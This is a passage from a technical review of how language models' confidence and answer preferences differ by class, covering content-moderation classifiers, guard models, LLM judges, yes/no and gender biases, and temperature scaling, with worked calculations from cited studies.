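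The bound also requires balanced data. The rule that always answers "no" with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated when 70% of the correct answers are "no", but it still scores 0.20. On a balanced set, its class-wise error would be 0.20. Reif and Schwartz's scores therefore imply miscalibration only on a balanced version of each task, and a model might be calibrated on the task's real mix of answers.

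### Safety-Flag: harmful and benign content

Content moderation is a natural test, because wrongly flagging harmless content and missing harmful content are both costly. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven public benchmarks into a single yes/no task:

- BeaverTails has prompts with responses that cover many kinds of harm.
- XSTest mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe.
- Ethics describes moral and immoral actions.
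- WildGuard includes prompts written to get around safeguards.
- Aegis follows a detailed list of safety categories.
- ToxiChat contains offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups, with toxicity that is often implicit.

Hu took 198 to 200 items from each dataset, about 1,400 in total, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Their agreement with the original labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 and 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement), but it was lower on Aegis, at 0.68 and 0.61.

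Each model answered "(A)" to flag the content or "(B)" to let it pass, and also gave a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Hu read the token probabilities of the two letters and rescaled them to sum to one. The main comparison covers six open instruction-tuned models. A false alarm is a benign item that the model flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it passes.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE, all | ECE, harmful | ECE, benign | Flags that are right | Passes that are right |
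|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 83% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 | 77% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 83% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 69% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 | 82% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 52% | 66% |

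The last two columns show precision, which Hu does not report. It can be calculated from the error rates when half the items are harmful. Llama flags 92.3% of harmful items and 84.8% of benign ones, so 0.923 / (0.923 + 0.848) = 52% of its flags are correct.

Hu splits items by true class and describes Llama as near-perfectly calibrated on harmful items and much worse on benign ones, with the reverse for OLMo. Llama's error is low on harmful items because Llama flags nearly everything with a confidence of around 0.9. A moderator who receives a flag doesn't know whether the item is harmful, and Llama's flags are hardly better than a coin toss.

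The published figures also indicate that both models are overconfident in the answer they overuse. If Llama is overconfident at every level of confidence, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence, 0.536 + 0.368 = 0.90. Flags are 89% of its answers, so its average confidence in a flag must be at least 0.89, even if it is fully confident in every pass. That makes its flags overconfident by at least 0.37. By the same calculation, OLMo's passes are overconfident by at least 0.10.

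Newer commercial models can have uneven confidence too. Hu also tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had a false alarm rate of 6%, a miss rate of 25% and an ECE of 0.146. On the same assumption, its average confidence was 0.99. Its flags were right 93% of the time and its passes 79% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 0.06 when it flagged and 0.20 when it passed.

Error directions barely changed across three random seeds, or when Hu left out any one benchmark. But when Hu swapped the meanings of A and B for four models on three benchmarks, the direction of error reversed in four of the twelve cases, all with Gemma or OLMo. On Ethics, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the others before the swap. Afterward, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Llama still overflagged, but its false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. Some of the apparent difference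 between harmful and benign content is therefore a preference for a letter or its position. Hu doesn't report calibration after the swap.

The precision figures also depend on the balanced test set. If only 5% of real content were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, 21% of Qwen2.5-32B's flags would be correct, though its confidence would not change.

### Does a larger model have better-justified confidence?

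From Qwen2.5 7B to 32B, overall ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.126, but ECE on benign items rose from 0.139 to 0.172. Even so, precision shows that the larger model's confidence was at least as well justified as the smaller model's, both when it flagged an item and when it passed one. Accuracy plus ECE is 0.99 for both models, so both were almost certain of every answer. Flags were right 83% of the time at both sizes, so both models were overconfident in them by about 0.16. Passes were right 76% of the time for the 7B model and 90% for the 32B model, so overconfidence in them fell from about 0.23 to 0.09.

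Because the model is so certain, its ECE on benign items is essentially its false-alarm rate, which rose from 15% to 19%. With about 700 benign items, that rise is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

Hu also ran the 32B model with a single seed and mixed numerical precision, using 16-bit numbers on WildGuard, Aegis and ToxiChat and a compressed version of the model on the other four benchmarks. Because of these weaknesses, Hu leaves the run out of the main ranking. Compression alone probably doesn't explain the extra false alarms, since they rose on all three 16-bit benchmarks. The drop in overall ECE is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.175 to 0.216 for the 7B model and 0.110 to 0.145 for the 32B model).

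Sabir and colleagues compared two pairs of base models by predicted class.

| Model | ECE, all | ECE, "male" predictions | ECE, "female" predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.156 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.193 | 0.179 | 0.249 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.253 |

In the Gemma pair, the larger model has better overall calibration but much worse calibration for "female" answers. However, the smaller model's error of 0.156 for "female" rests on very few sentences. Overall ECE can't exceed the average of the two class errors, weighted by how often the model gives each answer. The 9B model must therefore have answered "male" at least 97% of the time, leaving at most about 25 of the 771 sentences for "female", while the 27B model must have answered "female" at least 60% of the time. The larger model apparently switched its preference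 and, like the smaller one, was overconfident in the answer it preferred. In the Llama pair, calibration was slightly worse for both classes in the larger model.

### Base and tuned models on census data

The clearest case of tuning that adds confidence to one class comes from an older study, *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people from a US census survey, such as age and occupation, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. The facts do not determine the answer, and even a conventional statistical model trained on 1.5 million records got only 82% right, so near-certainty about most people cannot be justified.

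Cruz and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answer options, which reduces the effect of letter preferences. They call their measure ECE but compute it from the probability of the "above $50,000" class, so it is a class-wise calibration error. Tuning increased this error in six of eight pairs, for example from 0.20 to 0.27 in Llama 3 70B. The error fell in Yi 34B (0.25 to 0.19) and very slightly in Mixtral 8x7B. They also measured a signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 0.07 before tuning and overconfident by 0.22 after.

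The error increased most in Google's Gemma models, from 0.14 to 0.63 in the 2B version and from 0.24 to 0.61 in the 7B version. The tuned versions of both predicted "above $50,000" for everyone, with high confidence. Since 37% of the people earned that much, a model that gave this class a probability of 1 every time would have an error of 0.63.

The 7B model's accuracy was 37% before and after tuning, so the base version apparently also chose "above $50,000" for nearly everyone. But the base version's average probability for that class was at most 0.37 + 0.24 = 0.61, while the tuned version's was about 0.98. Tuning therefore made the model much more confident in a class it already overused, while also making it better at distinguishing the two groups. Given one person above the threshold and one below, the tuned version assigned the higher probability to the person above it in 84% of cases,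 up from 76%. This combination is a stronger version of what Reif and Schwartz suspected, though it comes from one family of early 2024 models.

When Cruz and colleagues asked for a numerical probability instead of a letter, calibration improved for most tuned models. Calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.33 for Gemma 7B and from 0.24 to 0.05 for GPT-4o mini. For Gemma 2B it fell from 0.63 to 0.28, but the stated probabilities no longer contained any information about who earned more.

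More recent comparisons of base and tuned models mostly pool the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, give only overall figures for the rise in ECE on MMLU, so readers can't tell whether the tuned models were more overconfident in some answer letters than others.

### Safety classifiers and models used as judges

Hu also tested four guards, which are models built to detect unsafe content, on six of the seven benchmarks. Hu left out Ethics because guards aren't designed to judge everyday morality. On average, the guards were better calibrated than the general models. But Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50%. Each wrongly flagged 5% or less of the harmless items. About 93% of the items they flagged were harmful, while 73% of the items Llama Guard passed and 66% of those ShieldGemma passed were harmless.

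Hu does not report the guards' calibration separately for flags and passes. If both guards are overconfident at every confidence level, the calculation used for Llama-3.1-8B puts the overconfidence in their passes at 0.20 or more. Their flags can't be overconfident by more than 0.07. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses were items it was not designed to catch. The other two guards, WildGuard and Aegis, had similar precision for flags and passes, but their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names.

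*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the most accurate guards but have less reliable confidence than its own LLaDA-Guard, which had an average ECE of 0.0875. It also counts errors made with confidence above 90%, a sensible measure for moderation. Neither measure separates false alarms from misses, and how much a confident error matters depends on whether it is a false alarm or a miss.

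Models also judge other models' answers, where the classes are "correct" and "incorrect", or "first answer better" and "second answer better". *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured the calibration of 14 such judges with five metrics, all pooled across verdict classes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) separates the classes. It uses human-labelled examples to estimate how often a judge accepts correct answers and how often it rejects incorrect ones, but these class accuracies don't measure confidence.

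*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) comes closer by defining bias in terms of calibration. For judges that compare two answers, the method takes a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is longer, and sorts them into bands by the judge's probability that the first answer is better. The bias is the largest gap in any band between the average probability and how often people preferred the first answer. Each gap is calculated as in the class-wise error formula. Using the largest gap keeps an average from hiding a serious error in one band, but it also makes the result more sensitive to chance in small bands.

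### Rare classes and small groups

Splitting answers by class leaves fewer in each class, and ECE includes gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers in one class, with confidences around 0.8, sorting them into ten equal groups will produce an ECE of about 0.10 purely by chance. With 1,000 answers, it will be about 0.03. A rare answer can therefore seem less well calibrated than a common one just because it is rare. Sabir and colleagues found a smaller effect when they drew random subsets for one model. Its ECE averaged 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, and varied five times as much between subsets of 50 as between subsets of 500.

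Class-wise error can make a rare class look better calibrated than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 messages are threats. A model gives "threat" a probability of 0.9 on ten messages, of which three are threats, and 0.017 on the other 990, of which 17 are threats. The model overestimates the probability by 0.6 on the ten messages, but they are only 1% of the total and its estimate for the rest is about right, so the class-wise error is only 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006.

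Henning and colleagues studied this on tasks with many rare labels. When predictions were grouped into probability ranges of equal width, such as 0.0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, 73% of the non-empty groups in a news dataset had ten items or fewer. Groups with equal numbers of items avoid this problem but put nearly all the cases where the model assigns the label into one wide group. Rare labels then look well calibrated even when they are not. Henning and colleagues instead group the items above and below a probability of 0.5 separately and give the two sides equal weight. In the example with threats, that would raise the error from 0.006 to 0.3.

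With their measure, they found that training methods meant to help rare labels can make a model's confidence in those labels less accurate. Showing a small BERT classifier more examples of rare labels raised its average F1 score over labels from 67.8 to 68.7, but also raised its calibration error on the rarest labels from 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points. The large models they tested, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, were less well calibrated than the best BERT classifiers, even with similar examples in the prompt.

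When data are scarce, comparing the average confidence in each answer with its precision is safer than using groups. This misses errors that cancel within an answer, but it gives a single signed number with a known margin of error.

### When token probabilities are hidden

Hu could not get token probabilities for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and recorded only its verdicts and stated confidence. The model's flags were right 89% of the time and its passes 82% of the time.

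Stated confidence had a lower overall ECE than token probability for all six open models in Safety-Flag, including 0.189 against 0.368 for Llama and 0.040 against 0.127 for OLMo. But a low overall ECE can again occur alongside calibration differences between answers. OLMo's flags were right 82% of the time and its passes 63%. If it stated a confidence of about 0.7 for both, it would be underconfident by 0.12 in flags and overconfident by 0.07 in passes. Hu's paper doesn't report stated confidence by verdict, but readers could calculate it from the released item-level data.

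Measuring class-wise error with more than two classes requires asking the model for a probability for every class, because a single stated confidence doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Comparing stated confidence with precision for each answer requires only the verdicts, the confidences and a few hundred labelled items.

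## Answer preferences that remain in recent models

Reif and Schwartz infer that subtler biases persist, and they cite a study of gender bias as an early example. Preferences that accuracy does not reveal are also common in recent models, but they vary so much between models and prompts that it is often hard to tell an old preference from a new one.

### Fewer errors, but a larger share due to gender

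In *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested three families of masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in text. Their main test was Winogender, a set of paired sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "she" or "he" needs more time for a project. The pronoun refers to the engineer both times, so a model that gets only one right must have reacted to the gender, which they call a gender error.

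| Model | Share of errors that follow the stereotype | Share that go against it | Total share due to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| T5 base | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| T5 large | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| T5 3B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

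The larger models made fewer errors overall and fewer gender errors, but the share of errors due to gender can still rise if other errors fall faster. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them due to gender, and a larger model makes 30, 12 of them due to gender, the count falls from 20 to 12 while the share doubles. Since DeBERTa's gender errors fell while their share rose from 0.20 to 0.41, the largest version must have made less than half as many errors as the smallest (0.20 / 0.41 = 0.49).

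The share of gendered errors rose because other errors fell faster than gendered ones as models grew, so the rise is not evidence of a stronger bias. The direction of the remaining gender errors is better evidence of bias, since almost all of them came to follow the stereotype in all three families.

A second test gives better evidence that the preference itself grew. Tal and colleagues had RoBERTa and T5 fill in the blank in "[blank] worked as a [occupation]", and the preference for the stereotypical pronoun was stronger in the larger versions. But the sentence contains no clue to the person's gender except the occupation, so a preference that matches employment statistics is not an error.

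### Three preferences in one yes/no answer

A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these explanations. It used 1.35 million calls to test ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, in 23 configurations that differ in how much the model reasons before answering. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

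A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of the two questions, so the first measure is:

Contrast = P("yes" to approve) + P("yes" to oppose) − 1

The contrast is zero for a consistent model, −1 for one that always says "no" and +1 for one that always says "yes". Huang measured it with the instruction "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". The average of the two contrasts is the preference for the word "yes", and half their difference is the preference for the option printed first.

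When "yes" was printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "yes" less than 5% of the time, a contrast of −0.91. When "no" was printed first, it answered "yes" about 26% of the time, a contrast of −0.48. The pull towards the word "yes" is therefore −0.70, a strong preference for "no", and the pull towards the first option is −0.21.

Because "yes" also has a meaning, this step cannot separate a preference for the word from a preference for affirming. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Each question has eight versions, covering every combination of wording (approve or oppose), letter assignment and printed order. Preferences for a letter or position cancel out over the eight versions. The remaining difference, the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones, is the verdict preference.

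| Model | Reasoning | Word "yes" | First option | Affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | off | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 8,000-token budget | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Opus 5 | off | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Opus 5 | maximum | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | high | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | none | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
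| GPT-5.6-Luna | high | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred the word "no" but showed no clear preference for either verdict when letters replaced the words. Its verdict figure rests on only 11 dilemmas because it often ignored the required answer format. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", but with letters it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time. This preference for the affirmative appeared with all five pairs of labels that Huang tried in full and at all three reasoning levels.

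Huang argues that a balanced yes/no test cannot detect a verdict preference because "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict. That explanation seems incomplete, because a preference for affirming should then raise the number of "yes" answers, yet Luna answered "yes" only about 48% of the time. Either a bias against the word "yes" cancelled the preference, or most of the preference appears only when labels replace the words. The second explanation seems more likely, because Luna favoured "I do" over "I do not" when these phrases served as arbitrary labels.

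The preference also depends on how researchers reverse the question. Luna's verdict preference was 0.42 when Huang changed only one word, swapping "approve" for "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the other course of action, the preference fell to 0.13, with an interval that includes zero, and a pull of 0.29 towards "no" appeared. The 0.42 figure therefore might not hold for other wordings.

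All 23 configurations had at least one answer preference that differed significantly from zero by the usual statistical standard. After correcting for the many comparisons and ignoring effects below 0.05, Huang still found at least one preference in 20 of the 23. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the largest preferences, but some kinds remained. Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" fell from 0.70 to 0.15. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for the last option, but the preference for "no" stayed at about 0.15. Luna's verdict preference fell from 0.42 to 0.32, then 0.22, as the effort setting rose, while its yes/no contrast barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini had no preference for "yes" without reasoning, but it had one of 0.18 at low effort and 0.10 at high effort.

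The effort setting does not reliably indicate how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99% of calls, and Luna produced none on 60%.

### Why a preference can be invisible on easy questions

Huang also had the models rate both courses of action on numerical scales. The difference between the ratings, θ, measures how strongly a model favours one course without any yes/no answer. The probability of endorsing that course in a forced choice then roughly follows:

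p = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here m is the strength of the pull towards an answer, and s is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, on a dilemma where the model has no preference (θ = 0), the pull makes the probability 0.88 or 0.12, depending on its direction. At θ = 0.8, the probability is above 0.99 in both directions.

The same pull in the shop's classifier would change its answers on ambiguous messages but not on obvious complaints, so a test made of easy items would miss it. Gemini 3 Flash's measured pull was close to zero for both word and position, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, 17 were close calls, so its near-zero result for word is much better evidence that it has little preference between words.

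The dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so these results show preferences and inconsistency rather than miscalibration. A lack of settled views probably does not explain them, because when the models stated their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the responses committed to one course of action. These decisions also agreed well with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87).

### Do models tend to agree?

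People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, a habit called acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for it on nine legal-text tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. For each question, Braun wrote a neutral version with two labels to choose from, such as "valid" and "void". In other versions, Braun asked whether the model agreed that a clause was valid, or whether it disagreed.

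The published English counts support Braun's conclusion that models have no general tendency to agree, but not the conclusion that in English they favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The first three columns below show how often each model endorsed the statement, for example by treating the clause as valid. In the "disagree" version, answering "no" endorses the statement.

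| Model | Neutral labels | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" across both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | 49% |

All five models endorsed the statement less often when asked whether they agreed than when choosing between labels, which is the opposite of acquiescence. But Braun's evidence that the models prefer "no" is flawed, because it compares "no" answers with neutral answers that rejected the statement, even for the "disagree" question, where answering "no" means accepting it. Compared with neutral answers that accepted the statement, "no" was less common than expected on that question in all five models.

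The contrast from the moral dilemmas does not rely on the neutral baseline. A model that answered the two opposite questions consistently would say "yes" half the time. In English, four of the five models exceeded that by 10 to 15 percentage points, so if they favour a word, it is "yes". In Polish, all five were above half, and in German the figures ranged from 43% to 67%. These models may instead have misread the "disagree" questions, which contain a hidden double negative. GPT-4o was the most consistent, endorsing about the same share of English statements under both wordings.

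### "No" as a default when knowledge is missing

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) examined whether "no" serves as a fallback answer. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o on seven datasets of factual questions. They first sorted the questions for each model by whether the model's relevant knowledge was correct, wrong or missing. To avoid yes/no questions at this stage, they had the model either answer freely or choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know".

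They then put each question in two formats, one answered "yes" or "no" and one with two written-out options. For each format, they subtracted accuracy on items where "yes" was correct from accuracy on items where "no" was correct. Their negative bias score is half the difference between the formats:

Score = ½ × (gap in yes/no format − gap in two-option format)

For example, a model might get 80% of the "no" items and 40% of the "yes" items right in the yes/no format, and 65% and 55% in the other format. The gaps are 0.40 and 0.10, so the score is 0.15. Because both formats test the same knowledge, the score measures only the part of the preference that comes from having to say "no".

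The bias was strongest on questions where the model lacked relevant knowledge, with a positive score in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying a text that contained the answer reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Printing "(A) Yes (B) No" as options also reduced the bias in most cases for every model except Mistral, which again suggests that the word itself matters.

An "I don't know" option shows how many "no" answers were guesses. When Song and colleagues offered it on questions Qwen had no knowledge of, Qwen abandoned 94% of its "no" answers but only 30% to 46% of its "yes" answers. The drawback was that Qwen also abandoned 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions where it knew the answer. Song and colleagues describe the effect as better calibration, but they counted answers and did not compare confidence with accuracy.

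In these tests, asking a model to reason step by step usually increased the bias towards "no", whereas reasoning reduced it in Sonnet 4.5. This may be because the older models reasoned only when the prompt told them to, while Sonnet 4.5 has a built-in reasoning mode. The difference in tasks may also matter, since reasoning cannot supply a missing fact but may help a model notice that "oppose" reverses the question.

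Song and colleagues saw no strong link between the bias and model size. Qwen and Mistral both had about 7 billion parameters, but Qwen had a clear bias and Mistral a weak one. The much larger GPT-4o was more biased than Mistral. However, a moderate effect of size would be impossible to detect with only four models from four developers.

### Accuracy on "yes" items and "no" items

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "might", "probably" and "must". For example, it is valid to infer that a parcel might arrive today from the fact that it probably will, but not the reverse. The researchers asked each question in a plain form ("Is it true that ...?") and a negated form ("Is it false that ...?"), so "yes" was the correct answer for two of the four combinations of inference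 validity and question form.

Hasan and colleagues average accuracy over the two combinations where "yes" is correct, and separately over the two where "no" is correct. They call the lower average the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. They turned reasoning off or down wherever they could, so the figures describe quick answers.

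| Model | Plain, "yes" correct | Plain, "no" correct | Negated, "yes" correct | Negated, "no" correct | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 37% | 76% | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 49% | 64% | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 83% | 37% | 71% | 0.594 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 25% | 76% | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 24% | 71% | 0.455 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95% | 35% | 94% | 9% | 0.218 |
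| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 3% | 88% | 16% | 0.095 |

The smallest Qwen model answered "yes" to almost everything, so its answers were highly predictable even though its overall accuracy of 55% looks like guessing. DeepSeek-R1 32B, which is over fifty times larger, behaved in nearly the same way.

The low floors of the strongest models are less convincing, because they come mostly from the negated questions where "yes" counts as correct. Suppose a parcel might arrive today. The official answer to "Is it false that it will probably arrive today?" is "yes", because "might" does not imply "probably". But "might" does not make "probably" false either, so "no" is a reasonable answer. Several of the benchmark's question forms treat a statement that does not follow as if it were false.

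The form "Does it not follow that ...?" has a different problem, because many English speakers hear it as an invitation to agree. Across all models, accuracy was 29% on this form, compared with 49% to 58% on the other four negated forms. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B each lost at least 60 points.

The plain questions avoid both problems. On these, Gemma 4 31B and Opus 4.7 were about equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items, and ten models scored above 0.5 on both. However, every plain "no" item is a fallacy, so a gap in accuracy can reflect difficulty as well as preference. Sonnet 4.6's 34-point gap might come from a preference for "yes" or from a failure to recognize these fallacies. A strong preference is the only plausible explanation for the models that answered "yes" in all four combinations.

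### How abstention can hide a preference

An option such as "unknown" can hide a preference between the other answers. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models on over a million prompts about gender, race and other social categories. One of their benchmarks, BBQ, offers a stereotyped answer, an opposite answer and "unknown", which is correct when the text does not settle the question. Another, UnQover, offers only two answers, neither of them correct.

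Instruction tuning often replaced biased answers with "unknown" on BBQ. The tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B answered "unknown" in more than half of the cases where their base versions had given biased answers. On UnQover, where the models mostly had to choose, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in small models. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ but favoured women as the answer on UnQover.

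The usual bias score for ambiguous questions rewards abstention directly:

Score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown" − 1)

Suppose a base model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 30 "unknown", 50 stereotyped and 20 opposite answers. Its score is 0.70 × 0.43 = 0.30. After tuning, it gives 90 "unknown", 8 stereotyped and 2 opposite answers, for a score of 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The score falls by four fifths, even though the stereotyped share of the answers other than "unknown" rises from 50 of 70 to 8 of 10. Abstaining is correct on these questions, so the tuned model is better at this task, but its score is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to choose.

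In some models, tuning changed the balance among the remaining answers as well as adding abstention. On questions where the text settled the answer, the average bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 31.4 to 4.8, on a scale from −100 to 100. This measure excludes "unknown" answers, so the model's other answers had become more balanced. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same measure rose from 17.7 to 31.0. Its score on ambiguous questions, on the same scale, also rose, from 12.0 to 15.7, because tuning changed more anti-stereotyped answers than stereotyped ones to "unknown".

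Jeong and colleagues also compared the internal activations of base and tuned models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. CKA between corresponding layers averaged above 0.94 in the five pairs they summarise. They conclude that tuning suppresses stereotyped associations rather than removing them.

The forced-choice results support this conclusion better than the activation comparison does. CKA compares the overall arrangement of the activations, but a stereotype might depend on a small part of it, which tuning could remove while leaving the similarity high. Jeong and colleagues found the largest changes in the later layers, which are closest to the answer.

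### The same bias or a new one?

Evidence that a bias survived training must show the same preference, in the same direction, on the same prompts before and after it. The forced-choice comparisons of base and tuned models come closest to meeting this standard. Most other findings show only that a newer model also has a preference.

Three versions of Claude Sonnet, all without reasoning, illustrate the difference. The figures come from Huang, and each version answered the same questions.

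| Pull towards | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "yes" | −0.70 | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| The first option | −0.21 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| The letter A | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| The affirmative verdict | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.26 |

The preference for "no" faded in Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 5 had a slight preference for "yes" instead. Sonnet 5 also had a verdict preference that the earlier versions lacked. The summary "Claude models still have a yes/no bias" would be true but would omit the change from "no" to "yes".

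A preference can also reverse with model size. On the logic benchmark, the difference between accuracy on "yes" and "no" items in the Qwen3 family was +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17 from the smallest model to the largest. The preference mostly became weaker but changed direction three times. The ambiguous negated questions affect these values but cannot explain the extreme ones.

Training can also add or strengthen a bias. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested for three biases known from human psychology in *Instructed to Bias*: the decoy effect, in which an inferior third option makes one of the other two more attractive; a preference for guaranteed outcomes over risky ones; and a tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. All three were stronger in instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4. These biases concern the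 content of the options rather than a particular word or letter, so fixing one kind of bias may not affect the other.

A model's answer preferences can change even when its name does not. Huang compared Sonnet 4.6's answers to matching questions in June and August 2026 and found that a measure of its preference for the last option had roughly halved, while its yes/no contrast was −0.273 both times. Anthropic states that it does not update the weights behind a model name, so the cause may be the software that serves the model. A company that tested its classifier in June would need to retest it in August to know which preferences remained.

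## What corrections change and what they leave

Some corrections change only how confident a model is. Others shift its scores away from a class it overuses, which also changes its answers, and some retrain the model. Researchers have mostly tested each correction on the problem it was designed for, so a method that evens out the answers may leave the model's confidence unjustified.

### One temperature for every answer

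Temperature scaling divides the log score of every class by the same positive number T before converting the scores back to probabilities. With zₖ for the log score of class k:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. To choose T, one runs the model on labelled examples kept out of training and picks the value that minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

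Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a positive number, T, which keeps them in the same order, so the answers never change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that it is the only linear correction with this property. They also warn that a model may make no mistakes on a small set of labelled examples, in which case the best T is zero and the model becomes completely certain. One safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1.

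Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the Safety-Flag items, measured ECE on the other half, and averaged over 20 random splits.

| Model | T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

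ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, while false alarms and misses did not change. For five of the models, the remaining ECE is not far above the 0.03 to 0.04 that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance on about 700 items.

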